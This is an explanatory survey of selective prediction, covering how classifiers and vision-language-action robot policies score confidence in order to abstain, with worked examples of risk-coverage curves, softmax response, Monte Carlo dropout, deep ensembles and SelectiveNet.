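# Confidence scores for abstention in deep networks and in generative robot policies

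## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and how is abstention scored?

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models that can abstain. For example, a classifier reading a scan can return "benign", "malignant" or nothing, and if it returns nothing, a radiologist takes over. C. K. Chow analyzed a "reject option" for character-recognition machines in 1957, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Researchers took it up in robotics later. Many robots now run on neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that these networks have "no mechanism to abstain". They produce a movement for every image, including images unlike anything in their training data.

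To abstain sensibly, a model needs a confidence score, a number used to rank its outputs from most to least trustworthy. Classifiers have five standard sources for this score: the top class probability, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, a trained rejector head, and a loss with an extra abstention class. A network that generates robot actions has no single class probability, so it is unclear how many of the five have a working counterpart there.

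### The selective model

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) defines a selective model as a pair of functions (f, g), where f is an ordinary predictor and g maps the same input x to 1 or 0. The model outputs f(x) if g(x) is 1 and "don't know" if g(x) is 0.

The rule g could take any form, but it is nearly always a confidence score κ with a threshold τ, so that g(x) = 1 exactly when κ(x) ≥ τ. This is convenient because an engineer can add a score and a threshold to a finished network without retraining it, and can later make the system more or less cautious by changing τ. There is also a theoretical reason, which goes back to Chow and is restated by Rabanser (2025) in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a fixed loss c. If the most likely class has true probability p, answering has an expected loss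 of 1 − p, so the rule that minimizes expected loss is to answer when p ≥ 1 − c and abstain otherwise. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The best possible g is therefore a thresholded score, but it depends on the true p, and in practice only a network's estimate of p is available.

Two quantities describe how a selective model behaves on n test inputs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)}$$

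Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. The loss is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, which makes selective risk the error rate among the answers the model gives. Both measures are needed because a model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. A user can set a minimum coverage and minimize risk, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, or set a maximum risk and maximize coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) lists the second version as the bounded-improvement model.

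Either way, someone has to choose τ, and the resulting coverage depends on the data used to choose it. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a threshold on the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, aiming for 75% coverage. On new images, the classifier answered only 64% of the time. They propose setting the threshold on held-out inputs instead, which need no labels because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true coverage then lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of held-out inputs. At 95% certainty, this margin is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 inputs. With 20 inputs, a realistic number when each one is a run on a physical robot, it is about 30 percentage points.

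### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold to accept one more input at a time traces out a risk-coverage curve. For example, a predictor might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong on five inputs ordered from highest to lowest confidence.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Newest output | Selective risk | Selective risk if the ranking were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
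| 2 | 40% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages the selective risk over all coverage levels. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes it for a finite test set by adding up the risks at each coverage level and dividing by the number of inputs. For the risks in the table, this gives (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.197. Lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and score 0.13. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 0.4 at every coverage level, so its expected AURC would also be 0.4.

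Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the predictor still makes its two errors and the model must accept them at full coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives this minimum for a large test set as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. At r = 0.4, the minimum is about 0.094. A second model that errs on only 5% of inputs and ranks them at random has an expected AURC of 0.05, lower than the first model could achieve with a perfect ranking, even though the second model's confidence score carries no information. A low AURC can thus come from a good predictor, a good score or both. The 2018 paper proposes subtracting the minimum from the AURC, which leaves an excess of 0.067 in the five-input example. However, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues,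 2024) cites several demonstrations that this difference still varies with the predictor's accuracy.

Traub and colleagues also object that AURC weights errors unevenly. An error accepted early counts in every later average, and it has more effect on the first averages because they cover few inputs. In the example, the wrong answer in third place contributes 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 to the sum, about 0.78, while the one in last place contributes 0.2. In first place it would have contributed 2.28. A handful of mislabeled test images near the top can therefore decide which method looks best, though one might defend the weighting because confident errors are the dangerous ones. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones, before averaging. When they applied it to 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the order of the methods changed substantially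 on five. AURC is still the most common measure.

Researchers evaluate the score separately from the predictor using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where a risk score is a confidence score with its order reversed. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has two failures and three successes, which make six pairs of one failure and one success. Only one pair is in the wrong order (the failure in third place ranks above the success in fourth), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on how often the predictor fails, so it can't show whether the whole system is fit to use. It does allow a fair comparison of two scores on the same predictor, and it works for scores in any units.

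### Ranking is not calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is different from good ranking, and Luo and colleagues argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. The five inputs illustrate both points. If all five get a score of 0.6, the score is perfectly calibrated because three of the five answers are right, but it is useless for abstaining because any threshold accepts all five or none. If the three right answers instead get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two wrong ones get 0.96 and 0.95, the scores are severely overconfident, but a threshold of 0.965 accepts every right answer and rejects both wrong ones.

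The usual methods for fixing calibration therefore do little for abstention. Platt scaling, for instance, passes every score through one S-shaped function fitted on held-out data. Because that function is increasing, the scores stay in the same order, and AURC and AUROC do not change. Rabanser makes the general point that no increasing rescaling can remove ranking errors, and that reducing them requires a method that reorders the outputs.

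Calibration matters to someone who wants to set a threshold directly from the score's value, as in Chow's rule. Many of the scores for robots are distances or variances that can't be read as probabilities. These scores can only be judged by how well they rank cases, and their thresholds have to come from past runs. The conformal method, for example, picks a threshold from ranked calibration scores to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

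### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because the right output varies. If half the human demonstrators steer a robot arm to the left of a mug and half to the right, a policy trained on their demonstrations should be split between the two routes, and more demonstrations would not change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and in robots it is often harmless, as in this example, where both routes work.

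Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data. If no demonstration included a mug lying on its side, the network's output for that scene is an extrapolation, and adding demonstrations of similar scenes would improve it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around epistemic uncertainty because simply measuring the spread of a policy's outputs mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty.

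### Two kinds of robot policy

A policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The policies discussed here are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a pretrained vision-language model and learn to output motor commands from recorded robot demonstrations. They differ in how they represent those commands, and this determines which confidence scores are available.

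A tokenized policy generates an action as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. *OpenVLA* (2024), the standard open example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot episodes. It divides each dimension of the action into 256 equal-width bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions, and reuses the 256 rarest tokens in its language model's vocabulary to represent them. Each time step takes seven tokens, which *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) breaks down as three for moving the gripper through space, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. Because the policy is trained by next-token prediction, each token comes with a softmax distribution (a set of probabilities that add up to one) over the possible bins. The product of the seven chosen probabilities is the probability of the whole action. It measures how typical the action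 is of the demonstrations, given the scene, but whether it is related to the robot's success has to be tested empirically.

A diffusion or flow policy keeps the action continuous. It starts from random numbers and reshapes them, over several computed steps, into a movement. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe the flow-matching version compactly. During training, take a demonstrated action A and random noise ε, and mix them in the proportion τ (here a "flow time" between 0 and 1, unrelated to the threshold above):

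$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstrated action at τ = 1. The direction from the noise to the action is A − ε. The network learns to predict this direction from the mixture, the flow time, the robot's state and the camera images, and the function it learns is called the velocity field. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the velocity field in small steps.

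Suppose the action is a single number, the starting noise is −0.5 and the demonstrated value is 0.3. The velocity is 0.8, and four steps of a quarter each lead from −0.5 through −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3. In a real policy, the same intermediate action could have come from many pairs of noise and demonstration. A network trained with a squared-error loss learns the average of the directions those pairs imply, so the path can bend. This also lets one network produce both routes around the mug, because some starting noise flows left and some flows right. A diffusion policy works similarly, learning to remove noise in stages.

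*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that, with the inputs and the solver fixed, the starting noise fully determines the result. One can draw several noise samples and compare the resulting actions, but the policy assigns no probability to any of them. In principle, one can recover a likelihood by tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along the path, but Römer and colleagues describe this as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions.

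Flow policies, and many tokenized ones, output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions produced at once. The flow policy in *π0* (2024), for example, integrates its velocity field in 10 steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions. With chunks, the robot doesn't have to run a large network for every action, but it also has fewer chances to reconsider. On the benchmark described below, Yu and colleagues predict 16 actions and execute eight before taking a new observation. If a confidence score is computed once per chunk, the robot can therefore abstain only once every eight actions.

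The two types overlap. The model in π*0.6 (2025), for example, learns to predict tokenized actions and, with a separate set of weights, to generate continuous ones by flow matching.

### Episodes and the LIBERO benchmark

Unlike a classifier's answer, a single robot action can rarely be judged right or wrong immediately. The natural unit is the episode (also called a rollout), one complete attempt at a task, which is labeled a success or failure at its end. A policy may therefore produce dozens of chunks, each with its own score, but receive only one label for the whole episode. Coverage and selective risk can be applied to either chunks or episodes, as long as the "case" being counted is defined first, but results for the two are not comparable.

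Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated household in which a robot arm handles bowls, bottles, drawers and a stove. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and it has since become a general test bed for VLAs. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to move (Object) or what to do with them (Goal). The remaining hundred tasks mix all of these, and ten of them form LIBERO-Long, whose tasks chain several steps together. The simulator ends an episode as a success when every condition in the task's goal holds, for instance that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. The labels therefore need no human judgment, which makes it easier to collect thousands of them.

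Good policies now seldom fail on LIBERO. Yu and colleagues list average success rates of 76.5% for OpenVLA, 94.2% for π0 and 96.1% for their own largest model. At 96.1%, 500 episodes contain about 20 failures, too few to tell two decent confidence scores apart. Failures are more common when the scene is changed. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and surroundings, the same model's success rate drops to 45.1%, and the versions with smaller backbones drop to 31.3% or less. Römer and colleagues test failure detection on another altered version, LIBERO-Plus, which varies camera viewpoints and object layouts, among other things.

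### What a robot does when it abstains

A classifier that answers "don't know" needs to do nothing more, but a robot that abstains partway through a task needs a fallback action, since it may be holding a full cup over a table edge. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, lists three options for the robot after an alarm: stop, backtrack or ask for help. A robot can also ask for help before it moves. KnowNo, which *SafeVantage* (2026) cites as a case of selective prediction in robotics, decides when a robot's planner should request assistance because an instruction is ambiguous. The robot can also hand over to a human operator or to a second, more cautious controller, if one is available.

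Getting a robot policy to stop takes some engineering. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), several policies that no longer carried out a prohibited task from its starting position still completed it when they took over partway through. The proposed fix is to train the policy to hold its position as an explicit fallback, from many points along the task.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates coverage and selective risk on a robot. At each decision, the system considers eight candidate chunks from a VLA, selects one, and then either executes it or abstains based on a learned predictor of excessive contact force. The loss is 1 if the force exceeds a limit. Without abstention, 8.6% of executed decisions on LIBERO's Object tasks exceed the limit. Abstaining on a fifth of decisions lowers that to 3.1%, while task success rises slightly, from 68%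 to 71%. A perfect selector would remove every violation at 91% coverage, so the learned predictor rejects many harmless chunks and misses some harmful ones.

Those figures depend heavily on the chosen force limit. Singh and colleagues first used a single limit of 50 newtons for all tasks and found a violation rate of 45%, largely because ordinary skilled handling exceeds that limit. Of the expert demonstrations with the butter, 92% did. They then set a limit for each task from the forces in its demonstrations, and the violation rate fell to 8.6% before any model abstained.

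## How good are the confidence scores that can be read from a trained classifier?

An ordinary classifier can provide a confidence score without changes to its architecture or loss. Computing the top class probability takes one forward pass, or run of the network. Monte Carlo dropout takes many passes through the same network. A deep ensemble requires training several networks and running each one once.

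### Softmax response

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k)}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers with the first class, and 0.67 is its softmax response. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced that name in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, but practitioners had already used the score for years. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces the probabilities.

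Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why the top probability works so well as a confidence score, but they offered an observation from a network that reads handwritten digits. The units in its second-to-last layer that respond strongly to a real 8 respond much less, on average, when the network mistakes another digit for an 8. Many units contribute to this difference, which lowers the top probability.

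### Why a threshold on the true probability is optimal

Chow's rule sets its threshold at 1 − c, where c is a known penalty for abstaining. Thresholding is also optimal without a known penalty, if coverage is fixed. Suppose a model accepts an input that it would answer correctly with probability 0.7 and rejects one that it would answer correctly with probability 0.9. Accepting the second instead of the first leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2. The same swap reduces expected errors whenever a rejected input has a higher probability of being answered correctly than an accepted one, so the best rule at any coverage accepts every input above some probability and rejects every input below it.

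Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, adds that one can calculate the error rate from the reject rates. Raising the threshold slightly from t rejects inputs on which the classifier is right with probability t, so each rejection removes 1 − t errors on average. If the probabilities are correct, summing these reductions gives the expected error at any threshold without labels.

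Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, extend the result to other losses. They prove that the same kind of rule is optimal whether the user fixes a cost for abstaining, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. The rule accepts an input if its conditional expected risk is below a threshold:

$$r(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, f(x))$$

If every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is one minus the probability of the predicted class, which gives Chow's rule. If some errors are worse than others, the largest probability can rank inputs wrongly. Suppose that calling a malignant scan benign has a loss of 10 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. For a scan with a 90% chance of being benign, "malignant" is the better answer because its expected loss is 0.9, while that of "benign" is 1.0. For a scan with a 60% chance of being malignant, "malignant" has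 an expected loss of 0.4. The model should therefore accept the second scan before the first, although its largest probability is 60% rather than 90%.

Franc and colleagues show that a score is optimal if it puts inputs in the same order as r(x), even if its values differ from r(x). For a single threshold, the score only has to be on the correct side of that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

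### Where a network's probabilities go wrong

The argument is about true probabilities, which are hard to estimate with deep networks, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes. Networks tend to be overconfident. Uniform overconfidence would preserve the ranking of answers, but the errors are usually uneven. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that a single threshold can fail when a classifier overestimates one class and underestimates another. For example, if the classifier gives 0.85 to an answer with a true probability of 0.7, and 0.75 to an answer with a true probability of 0.9, no single threshold can accept the better answer and reject the worse one.

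One proposal is to use a separate confidence threshold for each class. On optical and radar measurements of English farmland with five types of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, the thresholds were chosen on the same 5,820 test pixels used for the comparison. Five thresholds can always do at least as well as one on the data used to fit them, so the experiment probably overstates the gain.

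A more common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T fitted on held-out data. Unlike Platt scaling on the final score, it can change how inputs rank by confidence, because the largest probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, in a ten-class problem, input A might have one rival class with a logit 1 below the top, and zero probability for the other eight. Input B might have nine rivals, each with a logit 4 below the top. At T = 1, B has the higher top probability (0.86, compared with 0.73 for A), but at T = 2, A does (0.62, compared with 0.45 for B).

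In practice, temperature scaling does little for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the excess AURC largely unchanged.

A classifier can also be nearly certain about inputs far from its training data, because the softmax can turn an arbitrary extrapolation of the logits into a probability close to 1. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class network and a single input variable. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network has learned that the gap between the two logits is 3x. At x = 1, the top probability is about 0.95. At x = 10, far outside the training range,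 the gap is 30 and the top probability is 1 to twelve decimal places.

Many other functions would fit the training data equally well, and far from the data some of them would favor the opposite class. Averaging over all of them would move the probability at x = 10 closer to 0.5 and barely change it inside the training range. Uncertainty about which function is right is called epistemic uncertainty. A single network computes only one of these functions, but Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles can provide several.

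### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of a network's units at every training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the network T times on each input, with a new random selection each time, and treat the results as the outputs of T slightly different networks. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining. It takes about T times as much computation, but the passes can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow.

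The theoretical justification for estimating uncertainty with dropout is a proof that training with dropout before every layer of weights approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Each random choice of units to drop then corresponds to one function that is plausible given the training data, and the spread of these functions' outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty.

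In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate is fixed in advance. A sensible estimate of which functions remain plausible has to depend on the training data, and a preset rate does not depend on it. They find it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, which suggests trying an ensemble of separate networks.

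### Deep ensembles

The method trains several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order, which was enough to make the networks differ usefully. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a standard technique for decision trees, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

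Near the training data, the loss pushes all five networks toward the same answers. Far from the data, the loss doesn't constrain their answers, so the networks may disagree. But they can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction, because they share an architecture and training data. An ensemble of five takes five times the training, memory and computation of a single network, which is often acceptable for an image classifier but would be demanding for a robot policy with billions of parameters.

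### Turning several outputs into one number

The usual method for both dropout and ensembles is to average the class probabilities over all passes and take the largest average. Rabanser defines both scores in this way, as softmax response applied to an averaged output. The alternative is to score disagreement, for example by the variance of one class's probability across the passes. These methods can rank inputs differently:

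| | Probability of "cat" in three passes | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.027 |
| Input B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Input C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ranking by average probability ties A and B and puts C last, while ranking by variance ties B and C and puts A last, even if "cat" is the top class for all three. If the averaged probabilities are right, C's answer is wrong 60% of the time, but a rule based on variance accepts it because every pass gives it a similarly low probability.

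Mutual information is a common score for disagreement between whole distributions. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual ones, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With two classes, if one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the mutual information is about 0.37. If both give 0.5, it is zero. The averaged probability and the expected error rate are 0.5 in both cases.

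By Chow's argument, the average is therefore better for catching a classifier's mistakes, since an error is equally bad whatever kind of uncertainty caused it. Disagreement is more useful when the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs, or when aleatoric uncertainty is harmless, as it is for a robot with two good routes.

### The 2017 comparison

Geifman and El-Yaniv were the first to compare these scores for abstention in deep networks. They trained VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. For each network, they computed risk-coverage curves for softmax response and for a dropout score. The dropout score was the negative variance of the top class's output over repeated passes with dropout in the last fully connected layer.

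On both CIFAR datasets, the curves for softmax response and dropout were nearly identical. On ImageNet, softmax response was much better. At 60% coverage, the accepted answers had an error rate of 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout.

Softmax response also worked well in absolute terms. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it classified every image. With a threshold set by the paper's procedure for guaranteeing a maximum risk, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

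The ImageNet result is evidence against one version of Monte Carlo dropout, but weaker evidence against the method in general. The score used only the variance, and dropout was applied to only one layer, which limits how much the passes can differ. The gap probably arises for the reason illustrated by input C. ImageNet has many similar classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, and a network can give the wrong breed a probability of about 0.4 on every pass. The variance is then low, so the answer is scored as safe, even though its softmax response is only about 0.4. Averaging the probabilities over the passes would have avoided this problem.

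### Newer networks and distribution shift

Softmax response still detects ordinary mistakes well. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, the architecture behind most current image models. It ranked the scores by AURC and by the alternative measure from Traub and colleagues. Simple probability scores did best for both architectures on test images from the training distribution, and softmax response and a generalized entropy score were among the scores that often ranked first.

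The ranking changed for images from other datasets. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the raw logits did best when the new images resembled the training classes, and scores based on distances between internal features did relatively better as the images became less similar. On the vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing a new image's features from a few main directions of the training features. Part of the explanation may be that the softmax discards information. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image that activates every class weakly can get the same softmax response as a typical one. The comparison included neither Monte Carlo dropout nor deep ensembles.

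Ensembles have usually performed best in tests on images. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles of five networks reduced excess AURC on CIFAR-100 more than temperature scaling or a training method that relabels uncertain examples did. Some of that gain could come from the ensembles' higher accuracy, since excess AURC does not fully correct for accuracy.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares a single ResNet-18, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, on heavily corrupted versions of the same images, and on photographs of house numbers, which the networks should detect as unfamiliar. Deep ensembles were the most accurate, the best calibrated, and the best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Dropout also improved on the single network, but by less than the ensembles did.

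Dropout's probabilities became less reliable on corrupted images. Accuracy fell from 93.6% on clean images to 57.8% on corrupted ones, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 25. A threshold set on clean images would therefore have accepted far more errors than intended. Rabanser and Papernot report that the selective model's ranking also fell further short of perfect as they corrupted the images more severely, and when they used tissue scans from a hospital that was not in the training data.

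The advantage of ensembles is less consistent on tables of data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also includes BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble had the best uncertainty scores on Adult, a dataset of census records, followed by the deep ensemble and then dropout. On a breast cancer dataset, the deep ensemble was slightly less accurate than the other methods, including a single network. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that BatchEnsemble did worse than a deep ensemble on images.

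These results support softmax response as the default for familiar inputs and a deep ensemble as the stronger choice if the extra computation is acceptable. It is less clear how dropout compares, because the newer experiments with it use small images and tabular data. The large gap found in 2017 was on ImageNet, and the newer experiments do not show whether a better dropout score would close it.

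### Regression

A network that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or the position of a gripper, usually outputs a single number with no indication of confidence. It has no class probabilities, so it has no softmax response. Chow's argument still has a counterpart when the loss is the squared error. If the network predicts the true mean, its expected loss is the variance of the target given the input, so the best rule is to answer when that variance is below a threshold.

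Monte Carlo dropout estimates it from T passes with outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and mean ȳ:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx s^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

The last two terms measure how much the outputs vary between passes. The term s² represents noise in the data, and Gal and Ghahramani calculate it from training settings such as the dropout rate and the number of examples. In this basic form, s² is the same for every input, so only the variation between passes affects the ranking and decides when to abstain.

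Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using the network to extrapolate well beyond the training period. With ordinary dropout, the network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread was large enough for a user to see that it was unreliable. The size of the spread depended on the network's design. They plotted two standard deviations for one type of unit, but eight for another to make the uncertainty visible.

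Deep ensembles treat noise in more detail. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train both with the loss

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A network can lower the second term by predicting a large variance where its errors are large, but the first term penalizes doing so everywhere. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the M means, and its total variance has two parts:

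$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If three networks predict 2, 3 and 4 centimeters, each with a variance of 0.25, the ensemble predicts 3 centimeters with a variance of 0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92. The 0.25 estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the 0.67, which is the variance of the three predictions, estimates epistemic uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than training ordinary networks and using only their disagreement. Adding more networks helped most away from the training points.

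Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested both methods on seven engineering datasets. They used 100 dropout passes and ensembles of five, and turned each variance into an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On data like the training data, both sets of intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Under conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as ship speeds above the training range or a new type of engine fault, the dropout intervals contained it 65% of the time and the ensemble intervals 60%.

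Under the same severe shifts, the ensemble's interval widths remained more reliable for ranking predictions by error than for estimating how large the errors were. The median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65 across the datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match. Abstaining on the widest intervals would therefore still remove many of the worst predictions, but a threshold chosen on the original data would accept too many of them.

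Generated robot actions are also continuous, so variance is an obvious candidate for scoring them, but it can be large just because several different outputs are correct. In the mug example, suppose the two routes pass 10 centimeters to the left and right of the mug. A network that predicts one mean and one variance minimizes its training loss by predicting the center, where the mug is, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. A diffusion or flow policy can produce either route, but its samples vary just as much, even if every one would succeed.

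## Does training a network to abstain beat thresholding its own probabilities?

An ordinary classifier trains on every example, including the kinds of input it will later decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exam to illustrate why this might be wasteful. The exam has ten questions, one per topic, and students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably get a better grade than one who spreads the same effort over all ten. Likewise, a network trained to answer only 80% of inputs might be able to devote more of its capacity to the inputs it answers.

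Researchers have trained networks to abstain in two ways. A rejector head is an extra output trained to determine whether the prediction is accepted, and an abstention class is an extra class to which the network can assign probability instead of choosing an answer. Both require a new training run with a special loss, whereas softmax response, the top class probability, is available from any classifier without further training.

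### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet, the best-known network with a rejector head, has three output heads on a shared body of layers. The prediction head f produces class probabilities, and the selection head g produces a number between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head h makes its own predictions for the same task, but only during training. After training, the network answers on an input x only if g(x) is above a threshold.

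The selective loss trains f and g together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_{i} g(x_i)} + \lambda \,\max(0,\; c-\bar g)^2$$

Here c is the target coverage, ḡ is the average of g over the training examples, and λ is a weight, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set to 32. The first term is the selective risk, with g as the fraction of each example that is accepted. The network can lower this term by reducing g on examples with a high loss, so if it were trained on this term alone, it could end up accepting only the easiest examples. The second term prevents this by penalizing the square of any shortfall in coverage.

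Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Accepting all four gives a selective risk of 0.65. Rejecting the last one lowers the risk to 0.2 without a penalty, because coverage is exactly 75%. Rejecting the third one as well would lower the risk to 0.1, but coverage would fall to 50%, adding a penalty of 32 × 0.25² = 2.

With this loss alone, training goes wrong early. A new network has not yet learned useful features, so which examples have low losses is largely accidental. Once g is close to zero for an example, that example barely affects the first term, and the shared layers learn almost nothing from it. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that the network then overfits to the wrong subset of the data. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss is the ordinary average over all examples, regardless of coverage. The total loss weights the selective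 and auxiliary losses equally, so every example continues to shape the shared layers.

*Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out that training still doesn't match use. During training, g only gives examples more or less weight, while in use the network has to accept or reject each input. The paper proposes making yes-or-no selections during training too, using a mathematical device that still lets gradients pass through them.

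The penalty also controls coverage only on the training data. On new CIFAR-10 images, a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the time, and one trained for 95% answered 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on g after training, using held-out, unlabeled images, as they do for softmax response.

With thresholds set in this way, SelectiveNet made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than softmax response or Monte Carlo dropout, both applied to an ordinary network with the same kind of body. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for softmax response and 1.08% for dropout, or about 69, 84 and 86 errors on the 8,000 accepted test images. Results were similar on house numbers and on photographs of cats and dogs, except that the three methods tied on house numbers at 95% coverage.

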